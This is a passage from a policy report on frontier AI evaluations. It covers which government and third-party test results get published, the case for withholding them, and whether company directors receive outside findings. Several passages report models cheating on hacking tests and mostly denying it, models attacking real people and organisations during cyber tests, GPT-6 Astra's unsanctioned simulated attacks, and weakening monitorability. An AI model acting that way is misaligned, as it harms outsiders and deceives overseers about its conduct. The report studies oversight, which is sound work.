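Evaluators have begun to propose terms that would not depend on individual negotiations. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, including Painter of METR, called for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, a wider subject than a single model's abilities, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

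On 28 July 2026, METR published its own proposal for outside investigations of incidents, covering the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Six of the agreement's seven questions closely resembled ones in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement left out the proposal's questions about wider patterns, more harmful behaviour and causes in training, so METR did not get all the terms it preferred, even though OpenAI was under heavy public pressure.

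Developers have published guidance too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests and is meant to inform emerging standards. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to each firm.

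The August statement on redactions would be an easy minimum for every evaluation, since a developer gives up no trade secret by letting an evaluator say that an important passage is missing. Developers would find it harder to let evaluators publish a sentence they dislike when it reveals something about an unreleased model. In that case, the contract could let the evaluator send its full report to the company's board or to a government institute, which could read the secret without publishing it.

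## Which government test results are published, and the case for withholding them

Sending a finding to a government institute does not make it public. By 5 May 2026, when NIST announced that CAISI, the US institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations, CAISI had published only four reports that named the models tested. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, covered more than 30 models, but by then the institute's reports on named models had covered five. The usual argument for withholding results is that developers would share less if the results circulated more widely, but the public record gives that claim only limited support.

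### Counting the published reports

The table lists the reports whose titles or official summaries name a model that an institute tested.

| Published | Institute | Model | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Both | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Capabilities and safeguards |
| 18 December 2024 | Both | o1 | Capabilities |
| 30 September 2025 | US | Several DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security and adoption |
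| 26 November 2025 | UK | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 | Misaligned behaviour |
| By 20 April 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking |
| 1 May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities |
| By 5 May 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 | Hacking |
| July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, compared with closed models |
| 17 July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities and safeguards |
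| 23 July 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | Hacking |
| 28 September 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| 23 October 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos 5 | Behaviour during a testing incident |

That makes at least twelve reports by December 2026: three joint, three from the US institute alone and six from UK AISI alone. The real total is probably a little higher. The British entries come from a list of UK AISI posts that ends on 26 October, and the count may miss research posts that name models only in the body. In slides from March 2026, NIST also listed a separate item called "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". One report can draw on several evaluations, so four reports against 40 evaluations doesn't mean that exactly nine-tenths of the work is hidden.

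Since December 2024, every report the US institute (CAISI) has published on a named model has been about a Chinese one. Seven of UK AISI's nine reports on named models cover models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither institute names a model from Google, Microsoft or xAI in any title or summary, although all three companies have agreements with CAISI.

The US reports do include American models for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese model as similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, in hacking ability. It also compares how many sensitive biological questions GLM-5.2 and American models block. So the US institute will publish findings about an American model's abilities, at least when a Chinese model is the main subject.

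The pattern has a practical reason and a political one, and either would produce the same list. The practical reason is that the DeepSeek and GLM models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the institute needs nobody's permission to test them and has no access to lose. As for the political reason, when the first DeepSeek report came out, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

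In June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The directive came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

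In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also noted that the order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability, which would keep at least some future results from the public from the start.

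Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, despite the pause. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, and late that month NIST still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as the centre's news. The directive made little visible difference for American models, because the US institute had not published a report on one for almost 18 months.

Tests under the White House's own framework are even more secret, because outsiders lack both the method and the results. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

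### From a full report to silence

A full report on a named model gives readers enough information to judge the conclusion for themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts Kimi K3's success rate on ExploitBench beside those of other models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Readers can see how far Kimi K3 trails the leading American models and how much of the gap might be due to chance.

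Publishing a trend across many models discloses less than publishing each model's results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving AI agent. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their abstract doesn't name any models, so the finding can help a minister decide whether to fund research on monitoring but can't help a bank choose between two AI agents.

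How much it matters that the tested models are unnamed depends on the result. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks and that all five cheated. A buyer could act on that without knowing the models' names. But most of the models would not admit it when asked, which implies that at least one sometimes did, and a buyer would want to know which.

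Leaving out model names also lets an institute publish findings that it would hesitate to link to a named product. In May 2024, UK AISI published chemistry and biology findings on leading models, identified only by colours such as Red and Purple. Six months later, it tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology and published none of the findings, although its American partner published its own biology scores in their joint report.

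The institutes did not say whether Anthropic had asked for that omission. The subject matter alone may explain it, because the American questions covered ordinary laboratory skills and the British tests may have come closer to weapons. Readers cannot tell from the omission whether the result was alarming or unremarkable.

Readers of the Sonnet report at least know that a biology test took place, so they can ask about the result. They can't do that for most of CAISI's 40 evaluations, because they don't know which models it tested. Some of those models were still unreleased when NIST gave the total.

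The institutes wrote the reports that carry their names, but neither has published a rule on what a developer may correct, cut or veto. The public knows more about OpenAI's power over the text of METR's reports than about its power over the British government's reports.

### Government tests in system cards

A developer controls the wording of its own system card. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) gave the government tests one sentence, disclosing that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" before deployment and that these evaluations were "not included in this report". The same card includes many tables of OpenAI's own scores on jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias and other topics, and describes the results of the company's external red-teaming.

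The institutes published their report 13 days after OpenAI's system card for o1. OpenAI may have been waiting for them to finish, or they may have asked it to wait, and either would be an innocent explanation. But a business deciding on launch day whether to use o1 had to rely on OpenAI's account.

The card's phrase "a version" also leaves unclear whether the institutes tested the near-final version of o1 that OpenAI used for its own tests of dangerous capabilities. After those tests, OpenAI improved the model's formatting and its ability to follow instructions, and judged that its earlier results still applied to the released model. The card does not make clear whether OpenAI thought the institutes' results still applied too. Formatting faults had hampered the version the institutes received, so the improvements could have changed its scores.

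Later cards disclosed more. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent described the government testers' seven universal attacks, and the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that Transformer cited in mid-2026 listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found. Transformer's article predates the cards of late 2026, so it doesn't show how Anthropic and OpenAI treated government tests by the end of that year. It also doesn't settle what Google does.

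These cards are more informative than a bare mention, but the company still chooses what to include. It is much more comfortable publishing a vulnerability that engineers have already fixed, which suggests that the process works, than a finding that it disputes or can't fix without delaying the launch. Outsiders can't check whether findings were left out, because the institutes don't publish a list of what they reported to the company.

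The institute could confirm in one line that the card covers every serious finding it had reported, or decline to confirm it. Readers would then know whether to trust the company's selection, without the institute revealing any technical detail.

### The argument for withholding

Officials rarely set out the case for confidentiality in full. It seems to need four premises.

1. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily.
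2. Developers would give less access if results went further.
3. Some findings would help attackers.
4. The lost access would cost more than publication gains.

The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold dangerous findings regardless of what developers do, but it doesn't apply to harmless ones. The other premises support secrecy only if all of them are true. In that case they justify withholding even a harmless score, so they deserve more scrutiny.

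#### Access is voluntary

Access is voluntary under the testing agreements in both countries, but that is a political choice. Legislators could require developers to submit their models, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic without a testing statute. The argument that voluntary access justifies confidentiality therefore holds only as long as lawmakers keep access voluntary.

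The reply is that a law can compel a company to hand over a model but can hardly make it help with the testing. UK AISI's most productive work with OpenAI in 2025 relied on weekly meetings, prototype safeguards and specially built test versions. A company acting under a legal order could supply only the finished model and a login. This is a good reason to value cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation requires secrecy. It also doesn't apply to models already open to the public, which an institute can test as any customer can.

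#### Developers would give less

A developer has reason to dislike publication, because competitors would quote an unflattering score in their sales pitches and a lawyer might later use it to show that the company had known about a fault.

However, developers also benefit from the tests. Specialists with access to state secrets evaluate their models for free, and developers can cite the tests to reassure customers. Refusing a government test also looks bad. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in the week before news of the pause broke. This suggests that the company does not regard government testing as a threat.

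But a developer can support an institute without wanting its findings published. A developer that resented publication could cooperate less without refusing a test. It could deliver the model five days before release instead of three weeks, or leave out the model's raw reasoning, and nobody outside would notice. The premise is therefore plausible but hard to observe, so it needs to be tested against what developers have done.

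#### Some findings would help attackers

In the earlier hospital example, the commands that broke into the server would clearly help a criminal, but the score of 3 in 20 would help very little. An institute can usually publish the score and leave out the commands, so this premise supports redacting a report rather than withholding all of it.

UK AISI has published more than scores. In February 2026 it published research on an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It had earlier worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. In ordinary software security, the person who finds a flaw typically tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

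That routine depends on there being a repair, and there is none for a weapons recipe. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even publishing only the overall result can be dangerous, because criminals can learn from it which model gives real help with a weapon.

If an institute published its biology findings only when they were reassuring, readers would soon learn to take silence as a sign of an alarming result. To keep an alarming result secret, the institute therefore has to withhold reassuring ones too. This may be the best defence of the missing biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it does not fit well with the American half of the same report.

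#### Lost access would cost more than publication gains

The last premise depends on how much good publication adds and how many tests the institute would lose by publishing, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose a confidential test does 100 units of good because the developer fixes what the testers find, and publishing the result adds 25 units because customers, regulators and other developers can act on it too. Ten confidential tests are then worth 1,000 units. If publishing meant the institute could run only nine tests, they would be worth 9 × 125 = 1,125 units, and publishing would be the better policy. If it could run only eight, they would be worth 8 × 125 = 1,000 units, the same as ten confidential tests.

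If a confidential test is worth *a* and publication adds *b*, publishing is better as long as the share of tests lost as a result is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). Anyone who asserts that secrecy is worth it implicitly claims to know all three quantities, but nobody has published an estimate of any of them.

Critics can question the value of confidential tests. A finding shared only with the developer does no good if the developer ignores it, and publication is one of the few ways to press the developer to act. Secrecy also makes the tests' value hard to measure. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* used publicly available evidence to analyse how companies respond to evaluations, and withholding findings leaves less evidence for such studies.

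Defenders of withholding can point to the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025 without pressure from any detailed government report. For faults that can be repaired like this, a short period of secrecy does the public little harm and keeps the details from attackers. The case for publication is strongest when the only remedy is to delay a launch, which is also when the developer would most resent it. A fixed deadline, after which the institute publishes whatever the developer has not addressed, would work for both kinds of fault. Whether developers would still hand over their models under such a deadline is again an empirical question.

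### What happened to access after publication

If publication frightened developers, access should have shrunk after the detailed reports. As far as outsiders can tell, it grew.

The November 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reflected poorly on the model's safeguards, but Anthropic still opened its new safeguards to repeated testing in 2025. OpenAI, the subject of the December 2024 report, did the same. By November 2025, UK AISI had also examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

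The same thing happened in 2026. UK AISI published its findings on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring. By mid-year, Anthropic and OpenAI were including UK AISI's discoveries in the documents they published with their next models. In May, Microsoft agreed to work with UK AISI on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

In four cases, an institute published a detailed report on a company's model and the company then gave the institute more to test. This is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the premise, that any detailed publication drives developers away.

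The evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the argument. In the United States, access continued but detailed reports on American models stopped. Developers may never have minded the 2024 reports, or they may have minded a great deal and stayed because the institute quietly agreed not to publish any more. The evidence fits both explanations equally well. A confidentiality clause added when the parties renegotiated their agreements could explain both the continued access and the end of the reports.

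The British record is more informative because publication resumed. UK AISI published its next report on a named model more than 11 months after the o1 report, and at least five more on named American or Chinese models followed within a year. But these may be the reports that developers minded least. For example, UK AISI described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, which a company selling to security teams might want to publicize.

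Two later publications, both unflattering to the companies involved, are a harder test of whether companies keep cooperating after such results are published. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that models had taken unsanctioned action against outsiders during its cyber tests. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI and had attacked "real people and organizations". In September, the institute added that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still drew on pre-deployment tests in December, but some of those tests date from before the summer, so it is too early to tell whether either company has reduced its cooperation.

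Timing alone can't settle the matter, because too much else changed at once. A new US administration took office 33 days after the o1 report. It renamed the institute, gave it new priorities and went through several directors. Models also became much better at hacking, which gave officials a reason of their own for secrecy. The best-documented decision to withhold results, the June 2026 pause, came from the White House, and the reported motives were security and a dispute over which agency should be in charge. No report of the pause mentions a developer threatening to leave.

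UK AISI published no new report on a model's capabilities between 23 July and 28 September 2026. It had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident while it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. A reader who didn't know about the pause could mistake the gap for a sign that developers had punished the institute for publishing its July reports.

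Better evidence would be a dated record of what each developer supplied before and after each report, in which version and for how many days. The institutes must have such records, and could publish totals from them without naming models or revealing scores.

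## Whether company directors receive the results

A company can keep a test result from the public and still show it to its own directors. Under its policy, Anthropic gives its directors regular reports on risk, which include outside test results when the company considers it appropriate. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release and has twice formally asked for a delay. But neither company appears to have promised to give its directors an outside tester's own report, and no public record appears to show that they received one before a release.

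### Four ways a board can see a result

"The board saw the result" can mean four different things.

1. The board receives the evaluator's own report.
2. The board receives a summary that management wrote.
3. The board may ask for the report, whether or not it ever does.
4. The board learns of the result when somebody publishes it.

A company's announcement that managers briefed a committee on safety tests shows that the committee got a summary, but it doesn't show that directors received the full results. The one-line summary in the earlier hospital example left out both the score and the unrepaired server, and a director can't discover such omissions by reading the summary more carefully.

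A right for directors to request test reports achieves little by itself. Evaluators use code names and secrecy rules to keep tests quiet, and directors won't request a report on a test they don't know about.

Directors can read published results like anyone else, but often too late to affect a release. The institutes' public report, which included o1's 45 per cent hacking score, came out 13 days after OpenAI released the model.

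The absence of a rule giving directors a right to test results does not show that they don't receive them, since the chief executive may forward the report anyway. Board papers and minutes are normally private, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a board is well informed.

### Anthropic

Test results might go to Anthropic's board or to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions about AI's risks, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke had joined the trust.

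Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. An evaluator's report that reaches the chief executive has therefore reached a director, but it does little to help the board supervise management unless the other directors receive it too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains the main rules on what the board and the trust receive. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out what its models can do, how it limits the dangers and why it thinks the remaining risk is justified. The company's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. They then "promptly share" their decisions, the report and the internal feedback on it with the board and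 the trust.

Outside results can reach the directors through that report, which must cover evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" and their results. The directors should therefore see at least management's account of some outside tests. But "as appropriate" lets Anthropic choose which ones, and the procedure does not require it to attach the evaluator's own text.

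The two managers who approve the report also receive "any available external feedback" on it, but the list of what the board and the trust receive mentions only internal feedback. If an outside expert told Anthropic privately that a draft's argument was weak, the policy would require Anthropic to share that criticism with Dario Amodei but not expressly with the rest of the board. This omission may be a drafting accident, and Anthropic may share such criticism anyway. Still, directors should want this kind of criticism most, because an outside critic does not report to the managers whose work is under review.

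Anthropic does not tie Risk Reports to releases. If it released a model a week after one report, and UK AISI had found a serious jailbreak in that model, the next regular report could come almost six months later. Anthropic would publish a separate analysis if the model was significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, but the step for notifying the board applies to Risk Reports and does not mention these analyses. The trust might hear sooner, because Anthropic's policy promises the trust, but not the board, regular briefings on matters that include capability evaluations.

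Directors also normally learn of a decision after management has made it. The exception is a decision that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger beyond what its competitors' models already pose. In that case, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also explains, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so they would have to see it before it took effect.

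Outside reviewers may also comment on a Risk Report. Anthropic must arrange a review if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. GovAI calls that a very high bar. For models below it, the trust can still demand a review at any time. Anthropic gave the trust that power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers. The company only has to consult the board about them.

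The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Directors could therefore have the report for 37 days before they read the reviewers' comments. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board finishes its own.

The board could also learn of outside results through employees. At least 200 of them receive the full report, so some would probably notice if it left out an alarming outside result that they knew about. They can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The board gets quarterly updates on these complaints, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic substantiates and that involves a material safety risk.

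### OpenAI

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, which is a separate corporation with its own board. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and Zico Kolter chairs it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions" and can require reports and information from management. This would let it obtain a report by METR or UK AISI, but it would have to ask. In September 2024, OpenAI had also said that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, which commits them to providing a summary but not the evaluators' own reports.

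An outside finding is more likely to reach the advisory group than the committee, and the group probably saw some account of the government testers' attacks on ChatGPT Agent. The company's leadership sits between the advisory group and the directors, and can shorten the account again before passing it on.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and needed two state attorneys general not to object. Unlike the British memoranda on testing, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names a court to settle disputes, and neither side can end it alone. It confirms that the committee can halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit. OpenAI also had to give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

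The same memorandum contains the clearest rule on what a director receives. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the corporation's board (the "PBC Board") and its committees. The chair receives "all information regularly shared with the PBC Board" and anything else about safety and security that management shares with that board.

This right depends on what management gives the corporation's directors. If managers sent them the hospital finding, Kolter would receive it too. If the finding stayed with the Safety Advisory Group, the clause would not entitle Kolter to see it, and the committee would have to ask for it. The memorandum does not mention outside evaluations.

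The rule gives Kolter information that the other nonprofit directors already had as of September 2026, because they all also sat on the corporation's board. But that overlap is due to shrink. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a commitment that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, would not sit on the corporation's board. The California memorandum gives only the chair a right to the corporation's papers, so it would not cover the second director.

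Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that monitor the restructuring, notes that the committee's members all serve part-time and that there is no public sign of staff who help them oversee the company. Even with a right to ask for the full evaluation report, a part-time director with no staff may reasonably prefer the summary, because the full report can run to dozens of pages of methods and caveats. The nonprofit could press for help, because OpenAI agreed in California to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

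OpenAI was also changing its written rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has separate chapters on input from outside experts and on who is responsible for managing risk. Under the older framework, OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations. Not For Private Gain considers the new one weaker because it states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". In August, the company said it would update the older framework, which predates the restructuring. That update would have been a natural place to give directors a right to receive outside findings.

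### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

At the other developers, more layers of management separate the testers from the directors. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026. A report that UK AISI sent to Google DeepMind's safety team would have to pass through DeepMind's managers, and probably Google's, before reaching an Alphabet director.

The safety frameworks that three of these developers published in early 2025 name internal decision-makers. Under these frameworks, Google DeepMind sent its plans for handling a dangerous capability to internal councils, Microsoft sent capability assessments to executive officers, and a leadership team at Meta decided whether to approve a model. The companies may have changed these procedures since. Even in 2025, the frameworks were weak evidence of what directors received, because a large company's board usually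 hears about risk through its standing committees, whose papers are private. An Alphabet or Microsoft director may have received a detailed account of an outside test through those committees, or may have received no account at all.

### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI compared

| Document and date | Recipient | What it receives | Before or after release? | Outside results mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
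| Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | Board and trust | The approved Risk Report, management's decisions and internal feedback | Not tied to releases | Yes, within the report, "as appropriate" |
| The same, when marginal risk is important to the case | Board and trust | The Risk Report, for their approval | Before the report takes effect; not tied to releases | Yes, within the report, "as appropriate" |
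| The same, on briefings | Trust | Regular briefings, including on capability evaluations | Not specified | Not separately |
| OpenAI, safety update, September 2024 | Safety and Security Committee | Briefings by management on evaluations for major releases | Not specified | Not separately |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safety and Security Committee | Reports and information that it requires from management | Whenever it asks | Not separately |
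| California Attorney General, memorandum, October 2025 | The committee's chair | Whatever management regularly shares with the corporation's board, and any other safety information it shares with that board | When that board receives it | No |

### Documented briefings

Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said in a podcast interview the next year that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This is one former director's account, and OpenAI has since replaced most of that board, but it does show that directors of a frontier developer can learn about an important decision at the same time as the public.

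OpenAI reported that by September 2024 the new committee had reviewed the criteria the company used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch, along with the results of the model's safety evaluations. This is good evidence that directors received some account of o1's evaluations, but it doesn't show that they saw the joint US–UK findings on the model, which the institutes published three months later.

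The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, and some of those requests also delayed a model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

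The committee therefore reviews at least some models before release and uses its right to ask. Management must have told it enough for it to know that something was missing. But the quoted testimony does not identify the models or the data, so the committee may have wanted either a fuller account of an outside test or more of OpenAI's own numbers.

Directors would have no reason to request a safety review if managers told them that none was necessary. In another part of the same trial, Musk's lawyer accused Sam Altman of releasing a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news outlet. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that the lawyer still had to prove, so the exchange is not evidence that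 Altman did this.

After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee therefore probably had access to the private report by METR and Redwood Research, but no public account names it as a recipient. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The public record does not show whether any director knew about this at the time.

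For Anthropic, the clearest case is the critical review of its February Risk Report that METR (2026) published on 8 May 2026. METR released an original and an updated version, each with an appendix explaining how they differed. From that day, every director and trustee could read METR's criticism in full. Management may have given it to them earlier, but there seems to be no public record of that.

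There also seems to be no public record of any developer's directors receiving a result from the US or British institute before a release, though they may have received one privately. Kolter's two requests for delay became public only because of a lawsuit, and a briefing that led to no delay would have been even less likely to become public.

### Whether confidentiality could keep a result from directors

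Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, the confidentiality of results is usually a poor excuse for managers not to tell the board about a test. A director may inspect a corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and in 2013 a Delaware court described a director's right to information as essentially unfettered. If the company refuses, the director can go to court, and the court may set conditions on the inspection.

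Delaware law also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting serious warnings to the board. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. A laboratory finding that stops with an AI developer's safety team would be a close parallel. Directors could meet this duty with honest summaries, however, and need not read every report.

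Whether directors receive the results still depends partly on the wording of the testing contract. Non-disclosure agreements commonly let a company share information with its own directors, but OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, a separate legal entity from the corporation. If only the corporation signed the agreement, it would cover the committee only if its text extended to affiliates or the nonprofit's directors. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they lack a director's right of inspection and would need a clause of their own. The White House Accord of September 2026 has provisions on boards, but it is a voluntary pledge and would not change a contract with an evaluator.

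#### An ordinary capability score

Suppose an institute tells a developer that its unreleased model solved 45 per cent of a set of hacking challenges. The score describes the developer's own product, and the main reason to keep it secret is to protect the developer from competitors. The developer can normally give up that protection, and it can tell its own directors without doing so. An institute might ask the developer to keep the score secret until the institute publishes, but it would have little reason to want it kept from the board.

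Contracts with private evaluators are similar. OpenAI's published terms treat an evaluator's findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. They restrict what the evaluator may do with the findings but leave OpenAI free to give them to its directors. If the directors never see the findings, a manager probably thought them unimportant or preferred not to raise them.

#### A report that contains the institute's secret methods

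A report that reproduces the institute's test questions might be marked for five named engineers only. A director is unlikely to train a model on the questions, but every extra copy can leak. Directors may also have other business interests. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The institute could put its conclusions, the scores and the severity of each problem in the main text, and put the test questions in an annex. The board would receive only the main text, while the engineers would receive both parts. Directors don't need the questions to decide whether to delay a release, just as they can act on an audit without seeing how the auditors chose which invoices to check.

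If the institute had not divided the report, management could ask it for permission to brief the board, or for a version without the test questions. Management could at least tell the directors that a restricted report existed, unless the contract forbade that. A director who insisted on seeing the whole document would have a strong claim against the company, but if the company handed it over, it might break its promise to the institute and lose access to future tests. A court might order the company to let the director inspect the report on condition that the director kept no copy. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI test.

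A clause that barred management from telling the board even the conclusion would be much harder to justify. The chief executive would be deciding on a release using information that the board, which supervises the decision, could not have. A company should refuse to sign such a clause, and an annex would give the institute the same benefits.

#### A classified finding

Classification is different because neither the company nor the evaluator can waive it, so it could keep a company from fully informing its directors. Suppose government specialists find that a model supplies a missing step in a weapons design and classify the result, and no director holds a security clearance. A director's right to information under Delaware law does not override federal secrecy rules, and a manager who passed on the details could be committing a crime.

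US rules for contractors that handle classified material allow boards to have uncleared members. The contractor needs cleared people in certain senior posts, and its board can pass a resolution excluding the other directors from classified information. The rules were written for companies such as arms manufacturers, and it is unclear whether they apply to a developer that only submits a model for testing. If they do, the excluded directors would still be responsible for the company but unable to examine its most serious risk.

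The government can reduce the problem by writing an unclassified version. It could write "We advise you not to release this model until we have retested its chemistry safeguards" without revealing any weapons design. The directors could act on that advice without knowing the reason, although they would have to trust the officials who wrote it. They could also ask the government to give one of them a security clearance. In 2024, OpenAI appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency who was used to handling classified material.

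A cleared director still could not explain the finding to uncleared colleagues. That director could vote to delay the release and urge the others to do the same, but the others would be relying on a colleague's word instead of management's.

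## Laws and pledges that name who must receive results

In September 2026, six American technology companies pledged that an outside auditor would report on their safety controls to a committee of their directors. No public testing agreement had included such a commitment. The pledge is voluntary, and it covers the auditor's reports, which may not include what UK AISI or METR found in a model. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, but these mostly direct information to state officials and the public. The European Union's code of practice provides for giving an outside evaluator's own report to a regulator.

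### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. News reports list Musk's company as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

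The Accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out as follows.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
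2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

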